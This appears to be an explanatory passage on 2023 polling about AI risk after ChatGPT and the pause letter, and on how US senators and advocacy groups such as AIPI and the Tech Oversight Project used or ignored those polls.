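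People also heard about the letters through news media that ChatGPT had already changed. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, or from about 50 articles a month to 377. Most of that increase came from the growth in coverage, and only a little from the higher share. The later period ends on 31 May, so it includes two months of reporting on the pause letter, and Ryazanov and colleagues make no formal claim about cause.

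### Were people who used AI more worried?

In YouGov's second April poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age explains part of this gap, so it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT raised concern than it first appears. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Older people also use AI much less. In Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), from 3–6 April, 88% of people aged 65 and over had not used any AI application in the past month, compared with 51% of adults under 35.

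A rough calculation shows how much age might matter. Suppose that concern depended only on age, and was 60% among adults under 35, 45% among those aged 35 to 64 and 30% among the rest. (These rates give 46% overall, the same as YouGov's result.) With the ages of the weekly AI users in Morning Consult's poll, concern among users would be

0.42 × 60 + 0.53 × 45 + 0.05 × 30 ≈ 51%,

and among people who had not used AI it would be

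0.22 × 60 + 0.49 × 45 + 0.29 × 30 ≈ 44%.

That is a gap of 7 points, but the actual gap was 26 points. The two polls defined use differently, so this comparison is approximate, but age alone probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

The remaining 19 points may not be an effect of using AI. People who think AI is powerful may be more likely both to try it and to fear it. Non-users were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction, which using a chatbot can hardly explain. Even if using AI had caused all 19 points, weekly users were only 16% of adults in Morning Consult's poll, so their experience would have added about 3 points to the national figure.

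The age pattern is uncertain, because older people were more worried in Monmouth's January poll (61% of those 55 and over, compared with 46% of those under 35). Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in ten weeks, so the difference probably comes from the samples or the wording. For the same reason, the drop from 55% in Monmouth's poll to 46% in YouGov's is not good evidence that worry fell.

### What people were afraid of

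The letters may have had more effect on what people feared than on how fearful they were. The best evidence is the British survey. The share of people who saw AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by 10 points, but people were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime (9–11%).

Even so, more people associated AI with other issues than with extinction. When YouGov asked Britons for their first thoughts about AI, 52% thought of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society, and 17% thought of its apocalyptic potential. In the United States, YouGov's August poll found 60% very concerned about misleading deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio), 54% about the loss of privacy and 50% about the replacement of jobs. In every YouGov poll that year, 18% or 19% were very concerned about extinction.

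News coverage had a similar balance. Ryazanov and colleagues sampled sentences from danger-related coverage. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger roughly doubled after ChatGPT's release, largely because of practical threats such as fraud and abuse. Vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled. But the share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of human tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%.

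People could also support a pause for reasons other than human extinction. A memo from Future Majority (2023), a political strategy group, reports 71% support for pausing the rollout of software like ChatGPT so that the government could study its impact on jobs and national security. Support was about the same in YouGov's first poll on the pause letter, though the question in the memo did not mention the end of humanity.

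## How did politicians use the polls?

Senators rarely used the polls in public. The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held three hearings on AI between May and September 2023, and no senator cited a poll about AI in any of them. Senators did discuss the pause letter. They also described the public's fears, but either gave no source or relied on what people had told them. Advocacy groups used the polls much more, timing releases to political events and telling lawmakers what voters wanted.

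The three hearings are a good place to look for politicians' use of polls. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, were drafting a plan to regulate AI, and evidence of public support would have helped them. But the hearings are a small part of what politicians said about AI in 2023, and a senator can read a poll without mentioning it.

### What senators said about public worry

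Blumenthal opened the July hearing by saying that people in Connecticut and around the country kept using the word "scary", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said he would tell people about the possible benefits, such as curing diseases, but the "science fiction image" of an AI out of control held their attention.

YouGov's polls found far more Americans very concerned about deepfakes than about extinction, which differed from what Senator Blumenthal was hearing. People who talk to a senator about AI are not a random sample, and some of what he heard after the May hearing was probably a reaction to how he opened it. He had played a clone of his own voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT, which he said had deeply frightened many listeners.

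In September, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the subcommittee that uncontrollable AI was science fiction. Blumenthal replied that the fear was "widely shared", whether or not it was based on fact. He gave no source, but Monmouth University's January poll supports his claim, at least when the question mentions the danger.

Blumenthal also spoke of a "deep appetite, indeed a hunger" for rules among businesses, consumers and people in general. He based this on the response to his and Hawley's plan over the previous few days and on his conversations with industry leaders, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). A month earlier, The Hill had reported better evidence about the public, AIPI's finding that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Only 13% did, according to the Washington Examiner. Hawley spent much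 of the same hearing asking Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, why parents should trust the company with their children, but he didn't cite the AIPI figure, which would have supported his argument well.

Other senators spoke of public attention in similarly general terms. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, began a floor speech that year by saying that AI was grabbing headlines and that Tennesseans had been watching the Senate decide how to handle it, according to the Congressional Record.

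Survey research came up once, in May, when Hawley brought up a paper which found that language models could predict people's survey answers from the news they consumed. He worried that companies, campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to manipulate voters.

Senators may also have been reluctant to seem led by polls. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, said in May that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down and not to "react to public sentiment". But he called this humbling, and said Congress would have to scramble to keep up with AI.

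Senators repeatedly said they should act on AI because Congress had failed to regulate social media in time. They also relied on their witnesses. In July, Blumenthal said he and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He said they had done so because witnesses at earlier hearings had said the law should not cover AI. Nothing in the three hearings shows a poll leading to a bill in this way.

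Lawmakers thought public reaction to the technology had moved Congress. Gizmodo's *Americans Are Ready for AI Regulation, Poll Finds* cites members who credited the strong response to ChatGPT and other chatbots. Hawley said in May that the hearing could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". These politicians credited the chatbots and not the letters, but their impressions can't show what caused the rise in concern.

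### The pause letter in the Senate

The letters did come up in the hearings. In May, Hawley listed the harms he expected from AI, including lost jobs and manipulated elections, and then asked each witness whether the signers of the pause letter were right (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected Hawley, saying that it asked for a halt only to work on systems like GPT-5, not to all AI development. He preferred to stop companies from releasing a system to about 100 million people before anyone outside had reviewed its safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed number of months. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical.

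Blumenthal warned that the rest of the world would not wait and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that nobody could enforce a pause and that nobody was pausing, because "this thing is a race". Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the open letter to draw attention to the problems. Other early signers gave Struckman and Kupiec similar reasons. In July, Blumenthal again said he did not expect a pause, and compared AI development to a gold rush.

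None of the senators mentioned that most Americans had supported a pause in polls that April. The omission matters less than it might seem, since a poll can't show whether other countries would pause too. But by leaving the polls out, the senators treated the pause as a request from experts and executives, although it was also fairly popular with the public.

Expert warnings may have changed how Blumenthal talked about AI. In May, two weeks before the CAIS statement, he quoted Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. By July he was talking about human extinction in his opening remarks, and he credited the warnings of many experts besides the three in the room.

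That could be an effect of the CAIS statement, but he did not mention the statement, and the three witnesses had described similar dangers in their written testimony. The subcommittee had also heard the idea in May, when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that people would be concerned by reports that AI posed an existential risk. He was predicting how people would react to the warnings, not citing a poll. Answers to questions that pollsters asked Americans both before and after the CAIS statement show little sign of such a reaction.

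### A poll released for the occasion

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, commissioned the firm Change Research to poll more than 1,200 registered voters. It published the results in early May, hours after White House officials met the heads of four leading AI companies. On 16 May, the day Altman testified, it promoted the poll again in a press release titled *My worst fear is that we cause significant harm to the world*. No senator mentioned the poll at the hearing.

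The group's main finding was that 54% of voters thought Congress should take swift action to regulate AI. With 1,200 respondents, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 1,200) ≈ 2.8 points,

so the majority is narrow but probably real. The wording helped, though. The action that voters endorsed would promote "privacy, fairness, and safety" and bring the greatest benefit to society with the least risk. It is hard to object to regulation that works this well, and nearly half of the voters still did not endorse it.

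The group also reported that only 15% believed regulation would stifle innovation, which Gizmodo took as a sign that voters didn't accept the industry's warnings. But about a third were undecided, and these two shares and the 54% who favored swift action add up to roughly 100%. All three therefore look like answers to a single question that contrasted swift action with the risk to innovation. If so, some of the 54% may also have expected regulation to slow innovation but still wanted it.

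Asked who should lead in making the rules, 41% chose Congress and 20% chose the technology companies. The Tech Oversight Project called this a two-to-one margin, which is accurate, but 39% chose neither. Support for Congress was almost the same among Democrats (42%) and Republicans (43%). Both figures are above the overall 41%, so support must have been slightly lower among voters outside the two parties.

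The group's deputy executive director, Kyle Morse, urged members of Congress to heed their constituents' call to protect market competition, data privacy and a free and open internet. The poll question mentioned privacy, but none of the findings the group listed concerns competition or the open internet, so on those points he was describing the group's goals rather than the poll's results.

### Did the polls inform lawmakers or support a position?

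The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wanted both to inform politicians and to persuade them. In a September 2023 release, it said it planned to give lawmakers and other influential people in Washington a "common, nonpartisan set of resources" to help them speak urgently about the need to control AI development. It said it would also advocate for guardrails itself. AIPI was nonpartisan in that it favoured neither party, but it took a side on AI, so lawmakers who received its polls also received an argument.

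The AI Policy Institute (2023) also planned its publicity. When it published its first poll, it held back the results on particular policies for a second release on 11 August, so the survey could make the news twice.

The best argument for such polls is that lawmakers otherwise hear from a narrow group of people. Of the nine witnesses at the three hearings, five worked for technology companies and four were professors. Blumenthal's account suggests that constituents who contact their senator are unusual too. A reasonably fair poll includes people who would never write to Congress, and it can show a senator that voters in the other party want much the same thing.

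However, lawmakers can't learn from polls what a good rule would look like. Kennedy said in September that most senators knew little about AI beyond a general sense that it might make life much better or worse, and that the Senate was not nearly ready to write a comprehensive bill. He and the Democrat Brian Schatz had proposed a narrower measure that would give consumers the right to know when AI had generated what they were seeing and who owned the system.

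There is stronger evidence that the groups used polls mainly to support existing positions than that the senators did. Both groups used their results to argue for regulation. Blumenthal and Hawley were already proposing licences and an oversight body without citing polls, although they could easily have cited AIPI's, which had found majorities for a federal agency and for a package of licences and audits.

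Advocates still cite the 2023 figures. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, includes AIPI's August 2023 finding that most voters wanted to slow AI development. It also correctly describes the answers on trust in technology executives as a six-to-one rejection of self-regulation (82 divided by 13 is 6.3). Reusing a poll nearly three years old is less misleading here than it would be on many subjects, because Pew's measure of concern has hardly changed since 2023 and the memo gives the dates. The memo is less precise under a heading about two thirds of Americans wanting AI regulation, where the figure is 64% of registered voters.

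The memo's most directly political figures come from a January 2024 AIPI poll, in which 77% of voters said that government should do more to regulate AI. In addition, 76%, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a local candidate who supported regulation because AI's risks were so large. Public Citizen concludes that voters overwhelmingly favour such candidates. But the question included a reason to choose that candidate and left out everything else that decides a vote. Hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem, so a candidate could agree with the 76% and gain very few votes.
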